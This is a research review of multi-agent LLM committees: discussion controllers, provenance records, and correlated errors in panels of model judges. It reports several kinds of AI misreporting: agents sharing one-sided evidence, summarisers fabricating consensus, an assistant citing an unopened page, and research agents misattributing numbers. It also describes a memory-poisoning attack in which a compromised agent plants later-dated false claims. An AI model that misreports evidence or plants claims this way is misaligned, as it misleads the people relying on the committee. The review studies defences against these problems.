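Babu and colleagues' system, Consilience, adds a controller that decides after each message what the committee should do next. First, every agent reports a probability for each option, and Consilience averages them. It then calculates six signals:

- Uncertainty is the entropy of the average belief, on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (all options equally likely).
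- Disagreement is the average distance between each agent's belief and the group's, using a standard measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence.
- Redundancy is a score for how much the latest message repeats earlier ones, based on word overlap and a language model's rating.
- Evidence gain, G, is a rating from 0 to 1 of how much the latest message adds a new fact that bears on the choice.
- Cost is the number of words in the discussion so far, divided by 1,000.
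- Premature consensus, P, is high when the group becomes confident early without much new evidence.

If p is the average probability of the leading option, t the round and K the number of options, then

P = p × (1 − G) when p > 0.70, G < 0.30 and t < K + 2, and P = 0 otherwise.

Suppose in round 3 the village leaders put 85% on East Town, and the latest message merely agreed, so G is 0.1. Then P = 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765. With three options, P drops to zero from round 5 onwards even if nobody has produced a new fact, so the signal is useful only as a warning in early rounds. G also depends only on the latest message, so a committee that has just shared everything can trigger the signal if the next speaker says "I agree".

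The controller then proposes one of four interventions. It can ask an agent to challenge the leading option, clarify a disagreement, or supply a new fact, or it can ask an agent that has spoken little to contribute. Some versions can also call a vote. The simplest version chooses by fixed rules. For instance, it asks for a challenge when confidence is high but recent evidence is weak, and it calls a vote only if a minimum number of rounds have passed, the agents agree, and P is zero. Other versions choose using a small neural network or a language model.

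Before carrying out the controller's proposal, Consilience tries every available intervention from the same point in the discussion. For each one, an agent writes a trial message and all the agents update their beliefs. Consilience then combines the six signals into one score, where lower is better. An intervention's regret is its score minus the best score. For example, suppose the four interventions score 0.30, 0.34, 0.41 and 0.52, and the regret threshold is 0.05. If the controller proposed the second, Consilience would accept it because its regret is 0.04, but it would replace the third, whose regret is 0.11, with the first.

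For a challenge or clarification, Consilience calls on the agent whose belief is furthest from the group's average. For new evidence, it picks the agent who has spoken least, on the assumption that this agent is most likely to have something left to share. The chosen agent's message joins the discussion, and the cycle repeats. At the end the agents vote, and their stated confidence breaks any tie.

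### What Consilience guarantees

Consilience's statistical guarantee covers only the choice of the next conversational step. The limit on regret comes from conformal calibration, which uses past cases to set a limit that new ones will rarely exceed. Among discussions that reach a given round, the controller's proposal has regret within that round's limit with probability at least 1 − α, where the developer chooses α. Consilience replaces any proposal that exceeds the limit, so the intervention it carries out always stays within it.

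None of this makes the committee's answer more likely to be right. The score improves when agents become confident and agree, even if they agree on East Town. The guarantee also covers each round separately, so with α = 0.1 and ten rounds, the controller could make one bad proposal in every discussion without violating it. And it assumes that new discussions resemble those in the calibration set. Babu and colleagues acknowledge all these limits.

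The guarantee may not add much in practice either, because Consilience has to try every intervention to calculate the regret and could simply pick the best one each time. The trials also take a lot of computation. With four agents and four interventions, each round requires four trial messages and sixteen belief updates. Only one of the messages enters the discussion, and the cost signal leaves out the rest.

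### Where the gains came from

On HiddenBench, Babu and colleagues compared Consilience with round-robin discussion, in which agents speak in a fixed order. Averaged over 12 models, accuracy was 26% with round-robin discussion and 83% with Consilience's rule-based controller. Single agents given all the facts were right about 70% of the time. They answered once, without discussion, which may be why the Consilience committees did better even though each of their agents had less information.

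Consilience's control of the discussion probably doesn't explain the whole 57-point gain. Its prompts also list each agent's private facts under a separate heading and tell the agent to share evidence that helps the group. The original HiddenBench prompts do neither, and Li and colleagues had already found that instructions of this kind help. A better comparison would give round-robin agents the same prompts.

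Babu and colleagues' own tests also suggest that most of the benefit comes from asking agents for facts they haven't shared. Their method of picking speakers was only slightly better than taking turns by one measure, and slightly worse by another. Removing the intervention that draws out quiet agents lowered the score by 4.6 points on average, and removing the request for new facts lowered it by 3.8. Removing challenges lowered it by 1.2 points, and removing clarifications made no difference on average. A developer can ask agents for unshared facts without using the rest of the method.

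### Newer models and real documents

Li and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which newer versions have since replaced, but the problem persisted in the next generation. In Babu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43.1% with round-robin discussion and 100% with the rule-based controller. It scored 95.4% when given all the facts.

In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the HiddenBench tasks with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They told the agents that each had a private piece of information, and discussion led to large gains. The gains were small on MedEInst, a medical benchmark where the decisive clue is weak compared with the shared case description.

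Their explanation starts with agents that privately favour one answer but publicly state the majority's. Let c be how often this happens when an agent disagrees with the majority, and a how often the agent then adopts the majority's answer privately too. Let γ be the net rate at which visible disagreement turns wrong answers into right ones. In their model, a small correct minority can win over the group only if

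c < γ / (γ + a).

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the limit on c is about 0.55. The gain from discussion tended to shrink as c rose above its limit, on HiddenBench and on two of the other three sets of tasks. But when Mansuri and colleagues made agents always state their private answers, only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini, gained more from discussion. The other three were already stating their private answers publicly.

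Those models held back evidence. Mansuri and colleagues designed a hiring task in which the better candidate is the one with more positive findings. The shared briefing has three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. If each of five agents also has one private finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, each agent counts 4 to 3 for the weaker candidate, although the full count is 11 to 8 for the stronger. If every agent then shares only the private finding that supports its own choice, the public count becomes 8 to 1 for the weaker candidate. Models that reason before answering tended to share evidence in this one-sided way, and turning their reasoning off increased the gain from discussion.

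*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most realistic test, with tasks built from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software code. Each task has a minimal set of facts that together settle the answer. Across eight models, including GPT-5.5, dividing these facts among several agents lowered the success rate by 22.9 points compared with giving them all to one. Making the agents find the facts in the original documents lowered it by another 19.9 points. Short messages contributed to the failures. On two sets of legal tasks, GPT-5.5 teams succeeded 55.3% of the time with a limit of 32 tokens per message and 78.6% with a limit of 128. Raising the limit to 256 brought no further gain.

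### When to stop asking

In a hidden profile, early agreement is almost no evidence that the agents have the right answer. Agents that have seen the same shared facts tend to agree at first whether or not the private facts would change their minds, so the likelihood ratio of their agreement is close to 1. If they agree before much new evidence has come up, the committee should keep asking for private facts.

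Stopping too soon can reduce accuracy. In one test with a small model, Qwen3-8B, Babu and colleagues drew each intervention at random from those within the limit. The two versions of Consilience that ran for nearly ten rounds were right 82.75% of the time. The version that stopped after about three rounds was right 64.5% of the time, and the one that stopped after about five was right 63.0% of the time. These versions also differed in other ways. An early vote isn't always harmful. On a set of travel-planning tasks, letting the language-model controller call a vote raised accuracy from 61.5% to 66.8%.

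New evidence isn't enough to justify stopping the discussion if agents select it to support their own view. In the hiring example, every message adds a new fact, so Consilience's evidence gain would be high and its premature-consensus signal would stay at zero, even as the committee moved towards the wrong candidate. Li and colleagues' two-stage procedure guards against this more directly by asking each agent for its best evidence against the leading option.

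Park and colleagues found that a coordinator often missed facts when it asked narrow questions, especially if one agent had nearly all of the facts. On finance tasks, this arrangement scored 31.4 points lower than letting agents take turns speaking about the whole problem. Replacing the coordinator's questions with "It is your turn to contribute" removed the extra loss caused by one agent having most of the facts.

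But open invitations also bring in messages from agents with nothing useful to say. On a set of tax problems, Park and colleagues gave most of the decisive facts to one agent and unrelated source material to agents that had none. The success rate was 21.2% when the final decision-maker read every message, and 68.9% when it read only those from agents with decisive facts. A real committee doesn't know in advance which agents have decisive facts, so it should at least let an agent answer that it has nothing to add.

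## Recording where each claim came from: two systems with provenance records

After the agents have shared what they know, another agent often writes up the discussion, and claims can become separated from their sources. A provenance record stores where a claim came from, who entered it and when, which makes it possible to check the write-up against the evidence. Most systems keep these records only so that engineers can trace errors afterwards, but two systems from late 2026 use them before the committee acts.

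### A gate between the debate and its summary

*Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (Masłowski and Chudziak, 2026) presents the Active Provenance Gate, which is meant to stop the agent that summarises a debate from reporting an agreement the debaters never reached.

When the debate ends, the gate gathers the public transcript, the documents that the agents retrieved and the agents' private notes into one fixed collection. Nothing outside this collection counts as evidence. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, drafts the summary. A stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checks each sentence for entailment, meaning that the sentence must follow from the collection and not merely be compatible with it. The gate then calculates

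provenance fidelity = supported sentences / all sentences

and publishes the summary if the result is at least 0.95. A summary of 19 sentences therefore fails if one sentence lacks support, while a summary of 20 can contain one such sentence. If the draft fails, the gate returns the unsupported sentences to the first model and tells it to remove or neutralise them. It allows up to three attempts, since drafts that still failed after two hints usually got stuck in a loop. After that it issues a divergence report, which lists the unresolved claims and the sources in conflict.

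The divergence report is a form of abstention. The committee gives no recommendation, but whoever takes over the case can start from the disputed claims. The 0.95 pass mark for fidelity applies to the share of a summary's sentences that are supported, while the 93% threshold for acting in the first section applied to the probability that an answer is right, so the two are not comparable. In a 20-sentence summary that scores 0.95, the one unsupported sentence may be the recommendation itself. Because the transcript counts as evidence, a summary that accurately repeats an agent's mistake can still score 1.

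Masłowski and Chudziak's test used 90 simulated debates in which a crisis committee with a fixed budget faced shocks such as conflicting sensor readings.

| | Fidelity of first draft | Fidelity after repair | Share ending in a divergence report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe conflict | 0.288 | 0.617 | 75% |
| Mild conflict | 0.183 | 0.586 | 60% |

Repair more than doubled fidelity, and the summaries it fixed kept 97.3% of their length, so the model was not just deleting sentences. But the gate still blocked most summaries, even when the conflict was mild. If a human handles every divergence report, the automation rate is 25% under severe conflict and 40% under mild conflict. These figures don't show whether the gate is too cautious, because they don't include how many of the blocked recommendations were bad. The first drafts may also have been unusually poor, since the prompt pushed the model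 towards consensus and gave it no option to report a lack of consensus. Adding that option would be a simple alternative to compare with the gate.

Gemini 3.1 Pro both guided the repairs and supplied the scores, so some of the improvement may come from sentences that happen to score well with that model. Masłowski and Chudziak acknowledge this circularity. They also asked 33 people, mostly students and graduates, to compare the gate's output with an ordinary summary. Two thirds found the ordinary summary more fluent, but in a deadlocked case 75.8% found the divergence report more faithful to the evidence, and they trusted it more (3.27 versus 2.45 on a five-point scale).

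### Showing agents both sides of a contradiction

In *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026) built and tested DebateGraph, a shared memory that controls what goes into a debate, whereas the gate checks what comes out. DebateGraph never deletes a claim, and it stores each one as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Ana, lives in, Porto". Each record also contains who wrote the claim, when it entered the memory, when it became true, when a later claim replaced it, a trust score, the type of source and the supporting evidence.

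Suppose the memory also contains "Ana, lives in, Braga". Most memory systems would pick one of the two towns before any agent saw the conflict. DebateGraph makes this step optional. In the "collapse" setting, agents receive only the top-ranked claim. The ranking favours claims that nothing has replaced, then the most recent, and uses trust and the number of supporting writers only to break ties. In the "surface" setting, agents receive every conflicting claim, along with its writer, its trust score, the amount of evidence for it and whether another claim has replaced it. The rest of the process is the same in both settings. Three agents debate for two rounds, and a judge gives the answer.

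To test the switch, Khan and colleagues planted false claims that contradicted the answers to 122 questions about long conversations. Each false claim was of the right type (a town for a town), came from a writer outside the debate and was dated 30 days after the true one. This imitates a compromised agent that can add claims and choose their dates but can't change existing claims. With collapse, such an agent can make its claim win just by dating it later.

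| | Collapse | Surface |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the right answer (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.116 | 0.456 |
| Questions on which the planted answer won | 22 of 122 | 7 of 122 |
| Tokens per question | 11,318 | 11,550 |

Surfacing the conflict stopped 16 of the 22 attacks that had succeeded, but allowed one new attack to succeed. The agents could see who wrote each claim, so an unfamiliar writer may have served as a warning. A compromised committee member might be harder to spot.

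The effect was much smaller under the team's original plan, which limited each search of the memory to 40 claims. Surfacing raised F1 on the attacked questions by 0.084, because the search found the planted contradiction for only 12 of 51 questions. With a limit of 200, the search found it for 40 of the 51.

The team also tried to keep lies out of the memory by scoring new claims partly on how well they connected to its existing contents. This rejected none of the 122 planted lies, and only three after several repairs. All the lies mentioned only people, places and things already in the memory, compared with 53% of the true answers, so the lies looked more familiar. When the agents could see contradictions, turning this filter on lowered F1 by 0.075, mostly because it marked true claims as out of date.

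The evidence beyond this test is weaker. On questions about Wikipedia articles, surfacing raised F1 by 0.111 when a conflict reached the agents, but the gain over all questions was too small to distinguish from chance. All the results come from one model, gpt-oss-120b. The agents were more accurate when given the whole conversation than with any way of searching the memory, though this took about 13 times as many tokens. The case for surfacing is therefore strongest when the full record is too long or too expensive to read.

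### Recovering a correct minority

Majority voting, like collapse, discards the reasons behind the losing answer. Yang and colleagues introduced AgentAuditor in February 2026. It instead records which agents took each step of an argument and compares their reasoning where it diverges.

It first splits each agent's reasoning into steps, then merges steps with nearly the same meaning, so that the solutions form a tree. At each fork, an auditor model reads the shared steps before the fork and the next few steps on each branch. It checks the arithmetic, the logic, the constraints of the problem and any added assumptions, then follows the better branch to the next fork. Agents that repeat the same argument form a single branch, so the auditor reads it only once.

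In one example, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8, so they need 36/12 + 24/8 = 6 pizzas. One agent added the two kinds of slice together before converting them to pizzas, which ignores the different number of slices in each pizza. Another counted Kate as a seventh eater, although the problem gives only the amount the friends ate. A majority vote chose a wrong answer. AgentAuditor rejected each mistake at the fork where it appeared and kept the one correct solution.

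AgentAuditor was about 3.2 points more accurate than majority voting, averaged over four benchmarks and four multi-agent systems. The gain came from cases where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right. On school mathematics problems of this kind, AgentAuditor recovered the right answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 6.7% for an LLM judge that read the full solutions and, by definition, zero for majority voting. However, it got 2.7% of the problems that the majority had answered correctly wrong.

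Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on examples in which the larger group was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so that it would not simply side with the majority. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, voting scored 29.8%, an untrained auditor 32.3% and the trained one 34.2%. The auditor sees how many agents support each branch, so the size of the majority may still influence it. The experiments used small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On the mathematics problems, the gain over voting was only 0.4 to 0.7 points with Qwen2.5-7B, which was already right more than 92% of the time.

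AgentAuditor can only choose among answers the agents have given. On MuSiQue, 83.1% of the errors made by voting were on questions that none of the three agents had answered correctly. All three agents gave the same answer on 40.1% of the questions, and that answer was right only 37.6% of the time. AgentAuditor left these unanimous answers unchanged because there was no disagreement to examine.

### When the cited source does not support the claim

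A record can point to a real and relevant source that doesn't support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked the citations in research reports by 14 models. For the 11 frontier models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to relevant pages, but the cited page supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, allowing more searching, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

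These percentages are approximate because a language model judged whether each page supported the claim, and such judges make mistakes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 624 citations, many with deliberate errors. One claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum but cited a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one, so the source was relevant but contradicted the claim. The judges' F1 scores for factual support were between 0.65 and 0.75. F1 here combines the share of accepted citations that are sound with the share of sound citations that are accepted. Judges with similar scores differed in how readily they accepted citations.

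People tend to be stricter than models when judging whether citations support a claim. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims and agreed with a model 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researcher did not. If the auditor in a gate like Masłowski and Chudziak's is too lenient, unsupported summaries get published.

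Checking for an exact match doesn't solve the problem either. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced 256 numbers in papers by AI research agents back to the agents' own files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only looked for the number somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

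The stricter checker also tests whether the words around a number fit the result it supposedly comes from. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the sound numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. But the strict checker certified only 23% of the numbers, and the annotators could trace most of the rest too. Failure to verify a claim is therefore weak evidence that it is false, and a committee that treats every unverified claim as unsupported will discard a lot of good evidence.

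Sometimes an agent cites a page it has never opened. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) describes a search assistant that was asked in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, and answered yes, citing PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss in March. Across seven model configurations, the cited page contradicted the answer 6.4% of the time when the model had opened no pages, and 2.3% of the time when it cited a page it had opened. Harder questions may account for part of the difference. A record that lists only the web address doesn't show whether the agent opened the page.

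### Separate documents with a common origin

Two records may name different documents that both come from the same wire story or press release, so the same evidence is counted twice. DebateGraph can make this error when it uses the number of writers to break ties, because two writers may have read the same article.

Documents can be linked in several ways. Metales and colleagues examined 150 pairs of similar news articles and judged that 123 of them shared an origin. News agencies accounted for 52 of these pairs, newspapers with a common owner for 40, syndicated content for 22 and press releases for 8. Recording only the publisher would miss most of these links.

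Recording the origin helps only if the agents use it. Metales and colleagues repeated their test of three copies with a table that listed each copy's outlet and original source. The share of false claims accepted fell from 76% to 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 100% to 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but barely changed for phi4 (from 90% to 88%).

Software can count the origins instead, but the more copies there are, the more likely it is to miss one. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, a program accepted any claim that appeared to have two separate sources. It recognised each copy with probability 0.92. If a liar sends out ten copies, the chance that the program mistakes at least one for a second source is 1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 57%, which matches the share of copied lies it accepted. It also rejected half of the true claims, because they had only one source.

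### Misreadings that a source record cannot show

A provenance record can be correct in every detail even when all the agents have misread the source in the same way. In Agarwal's byte-order case, the record would have shown three agents citing the right specification. Walters and colleagues found that, for seven of nine types of failure, questions that made one model fail tended to cause failures again when rerun with several models. Even with the current Wikipedia page in its prompt, Qwen3-8B endorsed 8 of 49 outdated claims about sport.

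An auditor can have the same blind spot as the model it audits. When Masłowski and Chudziak used Gemini 3 Flash to audit its own summaries, it wrongly passed unsafe compromises 85.6% of the time. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the auditor, the gate rejected 63.3% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also more capable, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from avoiding a shared bias. To find such a bias, a committee has to measure how the agents' errors correlate over many cases.

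### What to record

The failures above suggest the following fields.

| Field | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| The writer, with its model and prompt | A compromised writer planted false claims, and a model approved its own bad summaries. |
| The time of entry, set by the memory itself | The planted claims won because the attacker chose later dates. |
| The exact passage, or the experiment, metric and run | Agents attached real numbers to the wrong experiments. |
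| What the agent opened, and the date of the source | An assistant cited PayPal's website without opening a page and named a former CEO. |
| The original source, including any news agency, owner or press release | Copies of one report looked like separate confirmations. |
| Whether the passage supports the claim, and who checked | Citations led to relevant pages that didn't support the claims, and some judges were too lenient. |
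| Conflicting and replaced claims | Collapse hid the true claim from the agents. |

Recording the model and prompt won't reveal a shared misreading in a single case, but it lets developers look for one later by comparing the errors of similar agents. A trust score based on how familiar a claim looks is better left out, because the planted lies scored so well on it.

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a more detailed design, with added fields for criticisms, missing evidence and the action the committee eventually took. Nobody can overwrite an entry, so corrections appear as new versions. An incomplete or unreadable record never counts as approval. The design has not yet been tested empirically, and the approval rule would hold up many sound claims if it covered every claim that a strict checker failed to verify. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend sending unverified claims to a human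 reviewer. For that to work, the support field needs three values: supported, contradicted and not verified.

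## Nine AI judges worth about two independent votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, share errors. Kohli calls the models judges because developers use such panels to grade the output of other models. The judges never saw one another's answers, so any errors they shared did not come from discussion.

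The judges' task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or leaves it open. People disagree about questions such as whether a man playing a guitar on a stage is performing for an audience. Kohli therefore used ChaosNLI, a collection in which 100 people labelled each item, and counted the most common label as the right answer. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of three datasets. MNLI and SNLI use the three-way task above, while AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations is more plausible. Each sample had equal numbers of items with low, medium and high human disagreement.

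### From error records to effective votes

Kohli recorded a 1 for each item a judge got wrong and a 0 for each item it got right. The error correlation of two judges is the ordinary correlation between their records:

error correlation = (share of items both get wrong − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)),

where e₁ and e₂ are their error rates. If two judges each err on 30% of items, independent errors would coincide on 9% of them. If the errors actually coincide on 17%, the correlation is 0.08 / 0.21 = 0.38. That is close to what Kohli found on MNLI, where the average over all 36 pairs was 0.391.

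A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys turns this average into a number of effective votes. The average of n independent quantities, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. If there are k quantities and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean error correlation).

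For Kohli's panel, the effective number of votes is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Five judges already provide 1.96 effective votes on average, and adding more similar judges cannot raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The nine judges provided 2.35 effective votes on SNLI, 2.48 on AlphaNLI and 1.99 on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses to a prompt.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or sampling at a higher temperature left the MNLI figure between 2.15 and 2.18, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Using models from different companies also made little difference. The average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

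Li and Hai's average correlation of about 0.6 for open models from different families agrees closely with Kohli's 0.391. Li and Hai measured the correlation between the hidden scores behind the votes, and on that scale Kohli's figure is about 0.59.

### How much accuracy the panel lost

Kohli also estimated how accurate the panel would have been if the judges' errors had been independent. Kohli counted how often each judge confused one label with another at each of the three levels of human disagreement, then simulated judges that had the same error rates but erred independently.

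| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of nine judges | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The second row is a slightly unfair comparison for the vote, because a developer can identify the best judge only by testing all of them on cases with known answers. The gap between the first and third rows doesn't have this problem.

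All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On 22 of the 51, they split between the two wrong labels, so their disagreement was at least visible. On the other 29, they all chose the same wrong label. They were unanimous on 319 items in total and right on 290 of those, or 90.9%, compared with about 99.98% expected under independence. The threshold for acting on the suspected software flaw in the first section was 93%, so a unanimous panel with this record should still escalate. *JuryProbe* (2026) builds on Kohli's result by checking a panel's riskier "accept" verdicts against evidence.

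Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 5.79 effective votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI. However, Kohli simulated each panel by drawing ten labels at random from the human labels for that item, instead of following the same ten people across items. This removes any bias that a person carries from one item to the next, so the estimates are more useful as a measure of how much correlation comes from ambiguous items alone. The MNLI estimate implies a correlation of about 0.08, a fifth of what Kohli found among the models.

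### Giving some judges more weight

A majority vote weights all judges equally, so a better weighting might recover some of the lost accuracy. The classic method, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates each judge's reliability without using the right answers. It starts by treating the majority answer to each item as correct, then estimates how often each judge gives each label when a particular label is right. Next, it uses Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability of each answer, which gives reliable judges more weight. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle.

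Applying Bayes' rule in this way assumes that the judges err independently once the right answer is fixed. Suppose five judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and three of them always give the same answer. Those three always form the majority, so the method initially rates them as perfect. The other two each match the majority only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Their votes therefore have no effect from then on, and the method's answers are right 70% of the time. Counting the three copies as one vote would leave three independent votes, whose majority is right 78.4% of the time.

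In Kohli's tests, the Dawid–Skene method lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. It did best on AlphaNLI, raising accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% and closing 10.5% of the gap to independent judges. Weighting judges by their accuracy on items with known answers reached only 72.2% on MNLI. A third method used the correlations between judges' errors to rely less on judges that err together. It closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI to 86.2%. Kohli considers this method unstable and excludes it when reporting that established methods close at most 11% of the gap.

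In theory, reweighting votes should help little when judges are interchangeable. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that, for questions with two possible answers and judges with equal accuracy and equal correlations, the first section's limit for an infinitely large majority also applies to the best possible way of combining votes. Kohli's judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, which gives a limit of about 72% with a hidden-score correlation of 0.59. The match with the panel's actual accuracy is partly luck, because MNLI has three possible answers, not two.

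Real judges differ, though. Some may be more easily swayed by long answers, for example, and a method that detects this can correct for it. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for panels of language models that looks for such hidden influences without using known correct answers. It analyses how the judges' scores vary together and separates direct links between particular judges from a few hidden factors that affect many judges. One of these factors should be the quality of the answer, and CARE treats the others as biases. On a set of peer reviews, one of the supposed biases had a correlation of 0.49 with the length of the text.

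Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 small models per panel. On six sets of two-way judgments, the version of CARE for such data averaged 72.2% accuracy, compared with 63.9% for majority voting and 61.6% for Dawid–Skene. Their largest reported improvement was on a set of numerical ratings, where CARE's error was 26.8% lower than majority voting's. Averaging the ratings gave most of that benefit, and CARE's error was 9% lower than the average's.

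Kohli did not test CARE, but argues that it faces the same limit because models from one company are only slightly more correlated than models from different companies. This isn't a strong objection, since CARE can detect influences shared by models from different companies. A more serious weakness is that CARE normally assumes the strongest hidden factor is quality. If all the judges share a stronger bias, CARE will mistake it for quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human ratings when this seems likely.

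### Ambiguous items and older models

Some of the errors that Kohli counted may be reasonable answers. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of the sample with the most human disagreement. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's wrong answer. But ambiguity doesn't explain the main result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Ambiguity also doesn't explain the result on RewardBench, which has fixed right answers.

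Kohli's judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models seem to be no more independent. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on the same three datasets. The panel was worth 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI. Kish's formula implies mean correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48, which are higher than Kohli's on every dataset. Part of the increase may come from including up to five models from one company.

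Li, Yu and Li also compared the judges with the full range of human opinion. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% the third, a panel that unanimously picks the first label matches the majority but misses the disagreement. They found that estimating the human split as accurately as the 32 models did would take 2.3 randomly chosen people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. These numbers are higher than the effective vote counts, but still a small fraction of 32.

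### Why effective votes do not determine accuracy

Kish's formula describes the variance of an average, and a majority vote is not an average. Two independent voters who settle ties by tossing a coin are right no more often than one voter, although they count as two effective votes. With three or more voters, the formula can give the same number for committees with very different accuracy. Suppose three agents each get 30 of 100 questions wrong, and each pair gets 9 wrong together. All the correlations are then zero, so the committee has three effective votes. Both of these patterns fit:

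| Number of agents wrong | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 questions | 28 questions |
| One | 36 | 63 |
| Two | 27 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 9 |

The majority is right on 73 questions in pattern A and 91 in pattern B. With full independence it would be right on about 78.

Fortuna and Bertalanič derive a limit on how much voting can help when the votes are repeated samples of one model. If each sample is right with probability p and the error correlation is ρ, voting on a two-way question can improve accuracy by at most 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), however many samples there are. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.9, the limit is 4.2 percentage points.

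A committee with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, each with three prompts, whether product descriptions supported claims such as "colour: silver". The 21 judges had a mean error correlation of 0.36, equivalent to about 2.6 effective votes. Even so, their majority vote was more accurate than any single judge, and an expert who audited 100 unanimous verdicts overturned none. That result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, well below the 9.1% for unanimous verdicts on MNLI, though the questions were also more clear-cut. The vote's overall accuracy of 95.0% is less informative, because the team accepted most labels without expert review when the vote agreed with them.

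### More accurate models err more alike

The first section's figure of about 60%, for how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) and covers 71 models on the HELM leaderboard. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Kohli's error correlation is a different measure, based only on whether each model is wrong and not on which wrong answer it gives.

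More accurate models agreed more often in their errors. On HELM, two models whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average gave the same wrong answer about 13.5 points more often than two average models did. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company or architecture mattered more than this difference in accuracy. Accurate models may agree partly because the questions they still miss tend to have a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. Models from different companies can also make nearly the same errors. A Google model and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

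These shared errors also affect checking. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it had made the same ones.

A committee of the most accurate models may therefore be a poor choice. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven best judges and tried replacing one or two of them with other models from the pool. On every dataset, they found replacements that raised the committee's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made its errors more diverse. The models they removed ranked among the top six, and the ones they added ranked 15th or lower. They chose and tested the committees on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new items.

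Adding weaker models indiscriminately is not a solution either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Individual accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, with an average of about 75%. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, well above that average but below each of the top four models. When models were wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

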